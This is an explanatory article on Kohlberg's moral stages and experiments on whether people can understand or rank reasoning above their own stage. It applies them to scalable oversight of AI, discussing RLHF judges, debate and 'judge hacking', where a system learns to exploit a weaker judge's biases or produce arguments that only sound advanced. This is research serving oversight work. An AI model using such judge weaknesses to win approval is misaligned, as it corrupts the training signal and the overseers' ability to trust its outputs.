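# Overseeing reasoning from a higher developmental stage

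## Stages of reasoning and the problem of judging a stronger reasoner

In developmental psychology, a stage theory describes the growth of reasoning as a series of levels that come in the same order for everyone. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget built the best-known stage theory, for logical and scientific thinking. From the late 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended it to moral thinking. Researchers in Kohlberg's tradition then tested whether people can follow moral arguments from stages above their own. They reported that people understand reasoning at or below their own stage, and often one stage above it, but no higher.

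People who work on AI safety face a similar problem: they need to judge the work of systems that may reason better than they do. If an AI system reasoned at a stage above its human overseers, the psychologists' finding would be relevant to whether those overseers could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### What a stage theory claims

Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, lists five conditions that Piaget set for a level of thinking to count as a stage. It must differ in kind from the stages next to it, show up as a general pattern across many topics, have a fixed place in the order, absorb the insights of the stage below into a wider framework, and appear in every culture.

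The rest of the theory depends on how a later stage absorbs an earlier one. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, quote the psychologist James Rest on this point. In his view, a new stage transforms the old elements, together with new ones, into a new structure, rather than replacing the old stage or being added on top of it. Their example is a person who judges right and wrong by what the immediate group expects. Once this person sees that everybody else is probably doing the same with a group of their own, they begin to examine this way of judging, see its limit, and think about the social system that contains all the groups.

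### Kohlberg's stages and the Heinz dilemma

Kohlberg began by interviewing 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about invented moral conflicts. In the most famous one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let Heinz pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

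Kohlberg's 1971 conference paper *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* cites a national survey in which 75 percent of American adults said it was wrong to steal, though most said they might do it. When scoring answers, Kohlberg gave little weight to the verdict and sorted the reasons into six stages. The sample answers below come from Crain's account.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A sample answer about Heinz |
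|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it and do not punish it | Wrong, "because you'll get punished" |
| 2. Individual interest and exchange | It serves one's own needs or makes a fair deal | Right, because his wife "might return the favor some day" |
| 3. Good relationships | It comes from good motives and meets the expectations of family and community | Right: "He was a good man for wanting to save her" |
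| 4. Social order | It respects the laws and duties that keep society running | Wrong, however good his motives: if everyone broke the law for good reasons, there would be chaos |
| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any good society would protect, and fair ways of changing the law | Right: "Life is more important than property", though the judge should still punish him lightly |
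| 6. Universal principles | Everyone affected could accept it from anyone else's position | Right: a druggist who did not know whether he would turn out to be the druggist or the wife would put her life first |

People at very different stages can give the same answer. Children at stage 1 and adults at stage 4 can both say that Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law. The difference shows only when they are questioned further. The child can add little except that thieves go to jail, while the adult can explain what laws do for a society. A child at stage 1 can also approve of the theft, reasoning that Heinz asked first and did not take anything big.

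The stage 6 entry in the table describes how Kohlberg thought a person at that stage would reason. In 1971 he presented a 24-year-old man as an example. He later stopped scoring the stage because he and others were not finding people who consistently reasoned that way, and because his dilemmas did not distinguish it from stage 5. Stage 5 is also uncommon. In Kohlberg's long-term study, it did not appear until participants' mid-twenties and never became very prevalent.

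The fixed order of the stages has fair support. The first studies that followed the same teenagers over time found some who seemed to skip a stage and some who slipped back. Kohlberg then revised his scoring method and, to some extent, his definitions. He and his co-workers developed the new manual on seven boys from the original sample and tested it on 51 others, whom they had interviewed repeatedly over 20 years. Nobody skipped a stage this time, and about 6 percent showed signs of slipping back. Testing the manual on different boys was the right safeguard, but the findings still deserve some caution because Kohlberg had already changed the measure in response to results that didn't fit.

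The claim that a stage is a general pattern of thought is weaker. Crain reports that people answered at their dominant stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* records the objection that most people score at two adjacent stages, and some at three, out of only five. A person's stage is therefore a kind of average, and any limit that researchers measure from it has an imprecise starting point. Critics also object that Kohlberg's original sample was all male and that he ranked the stages by Kantian and liberal standards. If they are right, a higher stage on his scale is not necessarily a better one.

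Other stage theories divide development differently. Piaget found several stages in logical thought but only two broad phases in moral thought. Jane Loevinger described stages of ego development, where the ego is the framework through which people make sense of themselves and others. Robert Kegan described stages in what adults can step back from and examine. Michael Commons worked on general criteria for what counts as a stage, and *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* (Sonnert and Commons, 1994) uses them to redefine Kohlberg's stage 6. Commons also worked on hierarchical complexity, a measure of how many times a task requires organising simpler actions into higher-order ones.

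### Three claims inside the one-stage limit

The one-stage limit is the claim that a person who reasons mostly at stage *n* can understand arguments at stage *n* and below, often those at stage *n* + 1, and none at stage *n* + 2 or higher. Here, understanding an argument means being able to restate it without reducing it to an argument from a lower stage.

A listener at stage 2 might hear the stage 4 argument that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because society could not function if people broke the law whenever they had a good reason, and repeat it as "he shouldn't steal it, because he could get years in prison." The listener has kept the conclusion but replaced the argument for it, and may not notice the change.

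It is easy to run this claim about comprehension together with claims about ranking and about preference. They concern different abilities.

Strictly, the limit applies to comprehension. Boom and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments in which people could accurately paraphrase arguments no more than one stage above their own. They find it puzzling that people could manage even one stage up, because if a stage is a structure that a person either has or lacks, the next stage should also be out of reach. The mixed scores in Kohlberg's data suggest that many people already reason partly at the next stage, which may explain the result.

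Boom and colleagues asked students to rank statements by sophistication. The students ordered statements from below their own stage without much trouble but had difficulty with those from above it. A person may see little difference between an argument two stages above their own and one three stages above.

Preference means liking one argument better than another, and people do prefer reasoning from stages above their own. Crain describes studies by Rest in which adolescents understood lower-stage reasoning but disliked it. They preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it.

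These findings are compatible. A person at stage 3 can prefer both a stage 4 and a stage 5 argument to a stage 2 argument, yet have no steady view of which of the two higher-stage arguments is more developed. Such a preference separates low stages from high ones but is little help in ranking the high ones. The source of the preference is also unclear. Crain suggests an intuitive sense that the higher stages are more adequate, but a taste for arguments that sound advanced would lead to many of the same choices and be much less reliable.

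### Why training depends on a judge

Developers of AI systems need judges because many tasks have no answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, the system produces answers and a person marks which ones are better. Training then makes the system more likely to produce the kind of answers the person preferred. Developers often fit a second model to the person's verdicts so that it can score far more answers than the person has time to read. Either way, training pushes the system towards answers the judge approves of, and towards right answers only to the extent that the judge approves of those. The signal is the information the verdicts carry about which answers are right.

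Scalable oversight is the search for methods that keep this signal reliable as systems improve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions from earlier work. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more reviewers would ease the first problem, which is a shortage of time. The second is that reviewers cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even when they have enough time. The one-stage limit, if it holds, is an instance of this second problem.

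A weak judge's consistent errors do more damage than its random ones. If a judge is right more often than wrong and its mistakes are random, collecting more verdicts can make up for much of the error, but it does not correct consistent mistakes. For example, a judge who always favours confident answers will train a system to sound confident. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people rely on prior beliefs, intuitions and biases that an advanced system may learn to exploit, a failure researchers call judge hacking.

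The difference between ranking and preference matters in practice. A judge who orders higher-stage arguments more or less at random gives the system a poor signal, but if the judge reliably prefers whatever sounds higher-stage, the system may learn to produce arguments that only sound that way.

Using another AI model as the overseer does not remove the difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as a way for less capable systems to oversee more capable ones. One core research gap it names is that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. It also warns that some leading techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable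 oversight protocols in production.

### A difference in kind or in degree

Research on oversight mostly concerns capability gaps, which are differences in measured ability between the overseer and the system. Carro and colleagues, for instance, chose a debating model that outperformed their AI judges on standard benchmarks, and recruited human judges who were not experts in the debate topics. Such gaps are a matter of degree. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a study in which Engels and colleagues model the probability of successful oversight as a function of the gap's size.

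A stage gap is the number of stages between a judge and the reasoning under judgment. Kohlberg, following Piaget, describes stages as differing in the quality of thinking rather than in the amount or accuracy of knowledge. He gives the example of his son, who stopped eating meat at the age of four because it is bad to kill animals. His parents argued that some killing is justified and some is not, but he still refused meat for six months. Then he heard a story about Arctic hunters killing a seal, and said that the only meat he would eat was the hunters themselves. The boy knew the facts but combined them in a way that adults find startling.

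One gap can exist without the other. One of Kohlberg's subjects, Tommy, had an IQ of 120 but was slow in moral development. At ten, he thought it better to save many unimportant people than one important person, because together they own more furniture. Conversely, a system might know far more chemistry than its overseer and still argue in a way the overseer can follow once given the missing facts.

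If the system is ahead of the judge only in degree, then more time, better information and smaller steps should all help the judge, and oversight should deteriorate gradually enough for developers to anticipate it. A difference in kind is more worrying. The judge may mistake the argument for a simpler one and feel no difficulty, and extra time may not help. The judge's reliability might hold up when the system is one stage ahead and collapse when it is two ahead. Even checking the parts of the argument one by one could fail if the argument is at a higher stage because of how its parts fit together.

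The contrast is less clear than it sounds, because some people reason at two or three stages at once. Kohlberg's scale also ends at levels that some humans reach, so an AI system above every human would be off the scale. Whether the scale fits AI systems at all is an open question, even for proposals to train them to a high moral stage. The stage experiments also measured whether people understand an argument, while an overseer has to get the answer right. Tommy chose the many over the one, as plenty of moral philosophers would, but for a reason that none of them would accept.

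That last point leaves some room for a judge who does not fully understand. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that when a system surpasses its supervisor, oversight has to leave the supervisor something important that they can still judge. For software, it proposes that people stop reviewing every change to a program and instead review the much smaller set of decisions and contracts that the changes have to satisfy.

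Teaching might raise the judge's own level, and the judge's preferences might carry a usable signal even when the judge does not understand the reasoning. Other methods change what the judge has to do. Decomposition splits a question or an argument into smaller parts that the judge assesses separately. Verification tests a result without requiring the judge to follow the reasoning that produced it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, while the judge asks questions.

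## Experiments on understanding reasoning above one's own stage

The evidence for the one-stage limit comes mainly from three studies, published in 1969, 1973 and 1984. The researchers assessed each participant's stage, presented arguments typical of various stages, and checked whether the participant could restate each argument in their own words without changing the kind of reasoning.

### The paraphrase method

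Researchers first find the participant's own stage with Kohlberg's interview, which Stevens (1977) describes in *Moral Recognition Versus Spontaneous Production of Moral Reasoning*. The participant hears an invented dilemma, says what the person in it should do, and then answers a standard set of probing questions about why. A trained scorer assigns the answers to stages. Typically at least half fall at one stage and the rest fall at neighbouring stages, with fewer at stages further away. The stage with the most answers counts as the participant's own.

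This starting point is fairly rough. Stevens reports good agreement between scorers but little evidence on whether a person would get the same result in a second interview. Even a trained scorer sometimes had too little information to settle on a stage.

Next, the researchers need statements that represent each stage and ideally differ in nothing else. Boom and colleagues explain how Kohlberg's later scoring manual helps. It contains more than 500 model judgments and classifies each one's content (the action chosen, the values at issue and the type of consideration raised) separately from its stage. Boom and colleagues could therefore choose sets of nine statements for their sorting task that all supported the same action and appealed to nearly the same values. They could not keep the type of consideration constant, because the manual doesn't offer every combination.

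Whether a statement supports or opposes the theft must not reveal its stage either, so the researchers need statements such as the stage 1 argument for the theft, which Crain credits to Rest's 1973 study.

The participant then restates each statement, and the scorer counts the restatement as adequate if the reason in it belongs to the same stage as the reason in the original. The scorer ignores how elegantly the restatement is worded and whether the participant agrees with the argument.

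Restatements easily slip to a lower stage because people at every stage use much the same moral vocabulary. Peak (1979), in *Moral Development and its Explanation*, notes that Kohlberg counted 32 concepts and principles as the basis of moral discussion and held that people use all of them at every stage. In the chart of stages Peak reproduces, fairness and reciprocity appear at stage 2, but as practical exchange, as in "you scratch my back and I'll scratch yours". A listener at that stage who hears an argument about fairness will recognise the word and give it the stage 2 meaning.

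### A worked example

The following example is constructed from Kohlberg's stage definitions. A participant whose own stage is 3 hears this stage 5 argument for stealing the drug:

*People accept property laws because the laws protect everyone's interests. Nobody choosing those laws freely would agree to let them cost a person her life. Heinz may therefore take the drug, and people should change the law by fair means so that this cannot happen again.*

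In this argument, property rights are binding because free people would consent to them, and only as far as they would consent. The table shows four ways someone might restate the argument.

| Restatement | What has become of the agreement | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| "Owning things is a rule we'd all sign up to, but no one would sign up to dying for it. So the rule doesn't cover this, and we should rewrite it." | It is still the source of the law's authority and sets its limits | 5 |
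| "Society depends on people keeping its rules, and one of its rules is that you have to protect life. The courts should recognise that." | It has become a duty that the existing order lays down | 4 |
| "Everybody would agree he did it out of love. No decent person would blame him." | It has become other people's approval of his motives | 3 |
| "The druggist wouldn't give him a fair deal, so Heinz doesn't owe him anything." | It has become a trade between two people | 2 |

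All four speakers think that Heinz may steal the drug, and all four could truthfully say they agree with the argument. The last two even use the words "agree" and "deal". But only the first has reproduced the reasoning. The second comes close, and a quick reader might accept it, but unlike the original argument, it offers no way to criticise a properly enacted law that protects nobody's life.

Suppose the participant gives the second answer and also accurately restates a separate stage 4 argument. The highest stage they can restate is then one above their own, as the one-stage limit predicts. An adequate restatement of the stage 5 argument would count against the limit, although one such case could easily be a scoring error.

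The scorer also has to watch for participants who repeat the original almost word for word, because someone with a good memory can do this without understanding much. It helps to ask participants to put the argument in different words, and then to ask about a case where the stage 4 and stage 5 versions lead to different conclusions.

### What the studies found

Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg published the first of the three studies in 1969. By Stevens's account, they tested two groups of children, aged about 10 to 12 and about 13 to 14, on how well they understood moral statements and which ones they preferred. The children tended to rate statements one stage above their own as better than their own reasoning, though they found these statements harder to understand and paraphrase. Children who preferred a statement one stage up understood its implications 43 percent of the time, compared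 with 28 percent for children who preferred a statement two stages up.

These numbers support the claim that understanding declines with distance above the child's own stage, but they don't establish a point where it stops. If children could understand one stage up and no further, the second figure should be close to zero, but it is about two-thirds of the first. Even one stage up, the children failed more often than they succeeded, which is a weaker result than the usual summary of the research suggests. Stevens's summary gives no matching figure for statements at the child's own stage, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the difficulty of paraphrasing. It also reports the figures only for children who preferred the statements, and those children may have understood them better or worse than the rest.

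Rest continued this work in *The Hierarchical Nature of Moral Judgment* (1973), which examined both comprehension and preference. Later researchers based the one-stage limit on this and other experiments. In one of Rest's tests, 47 participants ranked statements from all six stages of Kohlberg's older scheme. Boom and colleagues report that this test gave no clear positive result, and they blame the small sample.

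Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Shelley Bichard returned to the question in *The Hierarchical Nature of Stages of Moral Development* (1984). According to Boom and colleagues, Walker's team objected that the earlier experiments had not used the full range of stages and had not ruled out that higher-stage statements were simply written in harder language.

Testing a restricted range of stages can create the appearance of a limit on comprehension. If participants at stage 3 hear no reasoning above stage 4, none of them can demonstrate an understanding of stage 5, and their comprehension will appear to stop exactly one stage above their own.

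Walker and his co-workers therefore used statements from five stages. They found each participant's own stage with the standard interview, and used criteria from its scoring manual to determine the highest stage the participant understood. They also addressed features of the statements unrelated to stage, and concluded that the hierarchical pattern remained after they controlled for the difficulty of the language. Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence for the limit, because it answers the two most obvious objections to the others. It also used a later version of Kohlberg's scoring system, so the pattern does not depend on the details of his early stage definitions.

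### Verbal ability as a rival explanation

The control for language difficulty accounts for how hard the statements are to read, but not necessarily for participants' verbal skill. A paraphrase test requires a lot of that skill, because participants must take in an abstract argument, remember its structure and restate it in new words. A person could understand an argument well and still paraphrase it badly.

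Verbal ability could explain the results only if people at higher stages were also considerably better with words. If the higher-stage statements were equally hard for everyone, comprehension would drop at the same stage for all participants. Under the one-stage limit, the stage at which comprehension drops rises with the participant's own stage.

Boom and colleagues report that, in a large normal population, interview measures of moral stage correlated with verbal intelligence at no more than 0.30. The highest correlation they know of is 0.49, from a study by John Gibbs and colleagues that compared a written measure of moral reasoning with a short vocabulary test. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, so the shared variation is at most 9 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second. A link of this size could blur or exaggerate the results,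 but it seems too weak to produce the whole pattern by itself. However, these correlations concern the stage at which people reason, and verbal intelligence could well be more strongly linked to their ability to restate other people's arguments.

Kohlberg assumed that a given level of moral reasoning requires a certain level of intelligence, including verbal intelligence, and that intelligence therefore limits which moral statements a person can understand. His theory thus predicts that some people will fail to restate a stage 5 argument because they lack the verbal ability. This makes it hard to tell whether a participant failed for that reason, because they had not reached the stage, or both.

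In their sorting study, Boom and colleagues kept the statements within each set to roughly the same length and scored the sentences for complexity on a scale up to 100. The averages for the three sets ranged from about 13 to 22, and complexity had no significant correlation with stage. Higher-stage arguments can therefore be written in fairly plain sentences. However, with only nine statements in a set, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

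Simple sentences can also contain unfamiliar ideas. The claim that a law binds people only because they would consent to it is short and uses no difficult words, but someone new to the idea may need it explained. The anthropologist Richard Shweder similarly argued that people's answers in moral reasoning tasks reflect the cultural knowledge available to them rather than a developmental logic. Matching sentence length and grammar does not rule out this explanation. A better test would compare people at different stages who have the same verbal ability and education.

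Another option is to measure comprehension in a way that requires less talking. Stevens lists five methods that Rest distinguished in research on moral judgment:

- producing an argument of one's own
- rating other people's arguments
- paraphrasing them
- recalling them
- matching a statement to another that makes the same point

A matching task would suit this purpose well. In the example above, the participant would hear the stage 5 argument and then choose the restatement closest to it. Someone who understood the argument but expressed themselves badly could still choose correctly, and someone who had reduced it to a trade or to good motives would probably choose a restatement that did the same.

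### Scoring comprehension with the theory's own manual

Walker and his co-workers used Kohlberg's scoring system to measure both the participant's own stage and the participant's highest level of understanding. Boom and colleagues chose not to do this. They considered the procedure very demanding and hard to replicate, but their main objection was that it presupposes what they wanted to test, that the stages form a valid hierarchy.

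Despite the circularity, the experiments did put the claim at some risk. The scorer could have found that participants at stage 2 gave good restatements of stage 5 arguments, and this would have refuted the limit even by the manual's own standards.

A participant's habits of speech can also affect both her stage score and her comprehension score. Someone who puts everything in concrete, personal terms might respond to the Heinz dilemma by talking about his wife and the druggist, and the scorer would place her at stage 3. Asked to restate an argument about the social order, she might again talk about particular people, and the scorer would decide that she had reduced it to stage 3, even if she had understood it completely. Across many participants, this would make comprehension scores correlate with stage scores even if the two abilities had little to do with each other.

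Defenders of the one-stage limit can also explain away counterexamples. If a participant at stage 3 restates a stage 5 argument well, a defender can reply that the interview missed some stage 4 reasoning or that the participant was already moving up, and either reply might be true. Peak applies the philosopher Karl Popper's standard, that a scientific hypothesis must rule out some possible observations, to Kohlberg's whole account of development and finds it lacking in explanatory power. The one-stage limit meets this standard better, provided that researchers settle a participant's stage before they score the restatements and don't revise it afterwards.

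### How anyone can understand the next stage

Boom and colleagues do not explain how people can restate an argument from the stage above their own. On their account of development, someone who can accurately restate a stage 4 argument seems to have already seen the limits of stage 3, so it is odd that they still score at stage 3 in the interview.

One possible explanation is that people reason at more than one stage. Suppose that a participant gives 55 percent of their answers at stage 3, 25 percent at stage 2 and 20 percent at stage 4. The scorer records stage 3, but the participant already uses some stage 4 reasoning, so it would not be surprising if they could restate it. Stevens describes profiles of this general kind as typical and interprets the answers above the main stage as the stage that the person is moving towards. If this is the explanation, the people who can restate the next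 stage should mostly be those who already use it some of the time. The limit on what a person can restate would then be the highest stage at which they ever reason.

Errors in measuring the participant's own stage would have a similar effect. Suppose nobody can restate anything above their true stage, and the interview places 20 of every 100 people one stage too low. Those 20 will appear to understand one stage above their own. Hardly anyone will appear to understand two stages above, because that would take an error of two stages. The data would show a one-stage limit, even though nobody in the study could understand a stage above their true one.

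A more encouraging possibility is that people can often understand reasoning that they could not have come up with. Stevens cites several examples from other fields. Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, and later David Olson, found that children recognise a shape before they can reproduce it. Another team found that children understand sentences that they cannot yet produce. Participants in Kohlberg's interview get credit only for reasoning that they come up with themselves, so the interview may place them below the level that they can follow.

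Stevens's own research supports the distinction. In four age groups from 15 to 72, Stevens compared Kohlberg's interview with Rest's Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people respond to ready-made statements. Stevens concluded that the two instruments measure different things and that researchers should not use them interchangeably.

The difference between understanding and producing reasoning matters for oversight because an overseer has to follow an argument but doesn't have to invent it. If people can understand reasoning above the stage they can produce, a human judge can oversee some reasoning above their own stage, and an interview will underestimate this ability. If mixed stages or measurement errors explain the results, judges only appear to have it.

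Thoma (2023) recounts that in the 1970s Rest questioned Kohlberg's strong stage model, in which people move from one stage to the next in separate steps, and came to describe development as a gradual shift from simpler to more complex ideas of social cooperation. That view removes the puzzle, because it implies that people partly understand several levels at once and understand arguments less well the further they are from the level they mostly use. The 1969 figures of 43 and 28 percent fit this description better than they fit a strict limit. Evidence from the Defining Issues Test is divided. Mark Davison and colleagues found support for the order of the stages in people's ratings, while *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* reports no clear stage order in data from 234 people.

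To benefit from a gradual decline in a judge's understanding, developers would have to measure that understanding directly, because the judge's confidence may not fall with it.

### Other kinds of reasoning, and educated adults

All three studies used moral arguments. Kohlberg's theory gives a reason to expect the same limit in other subjects, because it treats a stage as a general pattern of thought, and Peak notes that Kohlberg's account mirrors Piaget's descriptions of logical, causal and spatial reasoning. But the claim that stages are general is the weakest part of the theory, even within moral reasoning. If a person's stage varies from one moral dilemma to the next, we can infer little about what they can follow in chemistry or law from a limit measured on moral dilemmas.

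Each of the other stage theories would need its own test. Loevinger's stages of ego development concern a person's whole outlook, which is hard to put into a single statement for someone else to restate. The paraphrase method better suits reflective judgment, a stage account of how people justify beliefs about questions with no certain answer, because those stages concern arguments. Reflective judgment is also closer to what an overseer does when an AI system presents evidence for a disputed conclusion.

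Piaget's tasks can test whether a child understands an explanation without relying on a scorer's opinion of the child's paraphrase, which avoids most of the circularity in the experiments with moral dilemmas. In one task, a child watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one and says that there is now more water. Suppose an adult explains that nobody added any water or took any away, and the child can repeat the explanation. The researcher can then roll a ball of clay into a sausage and ask whether there is more clay. A child who has only learned the words will probably say yes.

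The evidence is also thin for educated adults, the people who would oversee AI systems. The 1969 figure for a two-stage gap comes from children of about 10 to 14. On a five-stage scale, only six combinations of listener and argument have a gap of two stages or more, and five of them involve listeners at stage 1 or 2. Most adults reason at stage 3 or 4. For adults at stage 3, only stage 5 arguments are two stages higher, and for adults at stage 4, a two-stage gap is impossible because the scale has only one stage above them.

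This leaves stage 3 adults listening to stage 5 arguments. The sorting study by Boom and colleagues came close to this situation. Its first group of Dutch university students scored, on average, about a quarter of the way from stage 3 to stage 4, though the questionnaire may have underestimated them because it included no statements above stage 4. These students sorted statements up to stage 5, but they only ranked them and did not restate them.

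A paraphrase test of that combination would also depend on stage 5 being a real step beyond stage 4. The psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues have argued that the difference is political, with conservatives tending to give stage 4 answers and liberals stage 5 answers. Boom and colleagues admit that they cannot completely rule this out for the higher stages. If Emler is right, an adult who turns a stage 5 argument into a stage 4 one may just be unfamiliar with how liberals argue, and could learn it without changing stage.

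## How people rank and prefer reasoning above their own stage

The psychologists who asked people to restate moral arguments also asked them which ones they thought were better. People preferred arguments from higher stages than they could understand. Boom and colleagues summarise several experiments in which participants favoured statements from stages above their own and rejected those from stages below.

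### Preference without comprehension

People can like an argument without being able to restate it. In the 1969 experiment, the children who preferred a statement two stages above their own usually did not understand its implications.

In 1984, Walker and his co-workers tested preference by having participants compare statements in pairs. Participants again valued the higher-stage statements more. The researchers also knew the highest stage each participant understood, so they could include some pairs that the participant understood well enough and some that they did not.

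A choice between two statements is easier to interpret than a rating, because some people rate everything generously. But it doesn't show why a participant chose the higher statement. They may see some merit in it, or may only have recognised the lower one as a kind of thinking they have outgrown. To test whether people can tell higher-stage statements apart, a researcher has to offer them two that are both above their own stage.

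### Sorting nine statements from simplistic to wise

The sorting study by Boom and colleagues included many comparisons of this kind. In it, 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students each put nine statements in order, one for each of Kohlberg's five scorable stages and one for each of the four steps in between. They did this once with reasons against Heinz's theft, once with reasons about a promise, and once with reasons for the theft.

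Participants ordered the statements from "simplistic, least sensible" to "high-minded, most sensible, wise", with instructions to ignore whether they agreed with the action. The researchers avoided asking which statement was the most moral, because the Dutch word for "moral" makes students think of old-fashioned precepts. But their wording combines sophistication with good sense, so the task measures preference as well as ranking, and a participant who found an argument sophisticated but foolish had no obvious place to put it.

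The researchers then correlated each participant's order with Kohlberg's. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A separate questionnaire measured the participants' own stage. One of the two Dutch groups did not take it, and a few other people had invalid or extreme scores, which left 442 people for the comparison by stage.

| Own stage | Participants | Average age | Mean correlation with Kohlberg's order |
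|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | 45 | 15.1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 234 | 19.2 | 0.48 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 163 | 22.9 | 0.62–0.63 |

People at higher stages came closer to Kohlberg's order, but they were also older and better educated. The procedure differed too, since the Russians sorted paper cards handed to them in a fixed order, while the Dutch students saw the statements in random order on a screen. Any of these factors could explain some of the difference between the groups. However, stage scores also predicted sorting within individual samples, with a correlation of 0.42 among the Dutch students and 0.33 among the younger Russians.

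These averages are lower than they may look. A person at stage 3 who put the five statements up to stage 3 in the right order and shuffled the four higher ones at random would have an average correlation of 0.92 with Kohlberg's order. Someone who could only separate the lower five from the upper four, and shuffled each group, would average 0.75. The actual stage 3 group averaged 0.48, so its members must have made many mistakes among statements at or below their own stage. Only 2 of the 749 participants put the stages in the same order all three times. Boom and colleagues think that people read the statements differently, for reasons often unrelated to moral development.

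The pattern is much clearer for whole groups. To find it, the researchers placed the nine stages along a line, spaced to make the average correlation as high as possible. The more regularly participants told two stages apart, the farther apart those stages ended up.

Boom and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented example of 50 people who sort four stages. Nearly all put stage 1 first, but many swap stages 3 and 4. The best positions for the four stages are −1.66, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.66. The correlation rises to 0.92, mainly because stage 1 is so far from the rest. A high correlation after this adjustment therefore doesn't mean people could order the higher stages, and the distances between the stages are more informative.

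For the Dutch students, who scored a little above stage 3 on average, the positions of the full stages rose clearly up to stage 4. They did not change significantly from stage 4 to stage 5, and the position of the step between them dipped. For the youngest Russians, who were about 14 and scored just below stage 3, the positions rose only to stage 2 in each separate set, or to stage 3 when the researchers combined the sets. Boom and colleagues conclude that this group ranked the statements from about stage 2/3 upwards as if at random.

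The more developed group followed the stage order up to a higher stage than the other group did. If the higher-stage statements were simply vague, both groups should have stopped following it at the same stage. The content of a statement could still disturb the pattern. In the youngest sample, one stage 3 statement stood out, and it was the only one that appealed to authority and important people.

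### Recognising a higher argument without placing it

In the sorting study, each higher stage looked better to people up to a certain point, and the stages above that point looked about equally good. A simple preference for higher stages doesn't explain this, because every step up would then look better than the last. People could see that an argument was above the ones they had outgrown, but not how far above.

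The number of useful comparisons depends on the point above which a group no longer ranks the statements in order. Nine statements form 36 pairs. If a group orders the lowest three and treats the other six as equals, as the youngest Russians roughly did, chance decides 15 of the 36 pairs. For the Dutch students, who lost the order only from stage 4 upwards, chance decides 3. These counts describe an idealised group, and real individuals are much less consistent.

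Training can make a judge like this less useful. At the start, an AI system may produce some crude arguments, and the judge's verdicts help remove them. Once all the system's arguments are above the judge's stage, the judge can contribute little more.

The part of the order that people get right fits Boom and colleagues' account of development, in which someone who has seen the limits of an old way of thinking can recognise them in someone else's reasoning. This could also explain why all the higher stages look alike. Stage 4 and stage 5 arguments both lack the faults that a person at stage 3 has learned to notice, and that person has no further basis for choosing between them. However, impressive-sounding nonsense could also lack those faults.

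### The Defining Issues Test

Much of the evidence on preference comes from the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that Rest and his co-workers first published in 1974. In the original version, participants read six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each with 12 short considerations such as "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld". They rate the importance of each consideration and then rank the four most important.

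*Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) describes two ways to score the answers. The older P score uses only the rankings and counts only considerations from stages 5 and 6. Each of these earns 4 points if ranked first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. The maximum over six dilemmas is 60 points, and the scorer converts the total to a percentage. For example, someone who ranks one stage 5 or 6 consideration first and another third in every dilemma earns 36 points, a P score of 60.

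The newer N2 score also uses the ratings:

N2 = P + 3 × (average rating of stage 5 and 6 items − average rating of stage 2 and 3 items) ÷ standard deviation of the person's ratings of these items

The researchers then rescale the result to compare it with P. N2 credits people for rejecting simple reasoning as well as for favouring advanced reasoning. The P score correlates at about 0.8 with the part of N2 that comes from the ratings, so the two tendencies mostly go together. This makes it hard to tell from the test whether a person is drawn to the higher stages or put off by the lower ones.

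The considerations are fragments of arguments, often phrased as questions. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) explain that readers have to complete them with ideas they already have. In their view, people rate an item highly if it makes sense to them and fits a way of thinking they favour, and low if it makes no sense to them. If so, someone who ranks stage 5 items highly understands them at some level, even if they couldn't explain them in an interview.

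Rest and colleagues support this view with experiments on judgments that people can't explain. In one, participants could pick which of two problems had a solution without knowing the solution, which is encouraging for anyone who has to judge work they don't fully understand. In another, participants liked irregular shapes they had seen before better than new ones, even though they had seen them too briefly to recognise them later. This preference came from exposure alone, regardless of the shapes' quality. Judgments without explicit understanding can therefore be informative or irrelevant, and a person may not be able to tell which kind they are making.

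A more direct check is to compare test scores with comprehension. In Rest's Moral Comprehension Test, participants read 11 paragraphs that each make a moral argument, and choose which of four sentences best expresses each paragraph's main point. *Alchemy and Beyond* reports a correlation of 0.67 between comprehension scores and the P score among 140 people, who ranged from junior high school pupils to graduate students. Among 96 people aged 25 to 28, the correlation was only 0.34.

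The two measures share about 45 percent of their variation in the first group and 12 percent in the second. A correlation usually shrinks when the people in a sample are similar to each other, as they were in the second group. But a developer would probably also be choosing overseers from a group of fairly similar adults. Within such a group, people's preference for high-stage considerations only weakly predicts how well they understand moral arguments.

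### Whether the ratings follow the order of the stages

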